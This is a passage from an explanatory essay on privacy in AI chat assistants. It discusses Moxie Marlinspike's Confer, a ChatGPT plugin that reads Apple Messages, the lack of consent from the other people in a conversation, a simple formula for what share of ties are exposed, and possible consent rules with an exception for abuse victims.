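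Marlinspike's own chatbot, Confer, goes further. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) reports that its design keeps conversations unreadable to the operator, hackers and the police. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the key stays on the user's device, and people with the expertise can check which code the service is running. Like WhatsApp's AI features, Confer relies on a trusted execution environment, so the same hardware attacks are a concern. Its privacy also protects users who misuse it. If Ruth pasted in her staff's stolen chats and asked who was disloyal, Marlinspike would have no way of finding out.

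### The other person's consent

Confer would protect Ruth's conversation with the chatbot but not the staff whose messages she had pasted into it. Every tie involves two people, and either of them can reveal it. *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, an August 2026 opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, discusses a new plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats and send replies. The user has to grant access, but nobody asks or tells the other people in the conversations. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for it, builds no permanent index and by default stores conversations on the Mac. These limits reduce what OpenAI keeps, but Lena still has no say in whether Omar's assistant reads what she wrote.

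A minority of users can expose most ties. If a share p of people, spread at random, let an assistant search their messages, a tie stays out of reach only when both people refuse, so the share exposed is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>.

If 30 percent of people agree, an assistant can reach 51 percent of ties.

People have always been able to show a letter to a friend, and The Jerusalem Post accepts that screenshots raise the same problem. But it argues that a screenshot reveals one message somebody chose to share, while an AI assistant can search years of correspondence whenever its user asks a question.

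People can turn on WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy to stop anyone in a chat from using its messages for WhatsApp's AI features, but the setting can't stop anyone from copying messages into another app. Requiring everyone's consent before an AI assistant can read any of a chat would go too far, because an abusive husband could then stop his wife from using an assistant to collect his threats for her lawyer. A fairer rule might let people share particular messages they have received, but require the other person's agreement before an assistant searches the whole history for what it reveals about that person. The wife would still need an exception, because her husband's threats may be scattered across ten years of messages.
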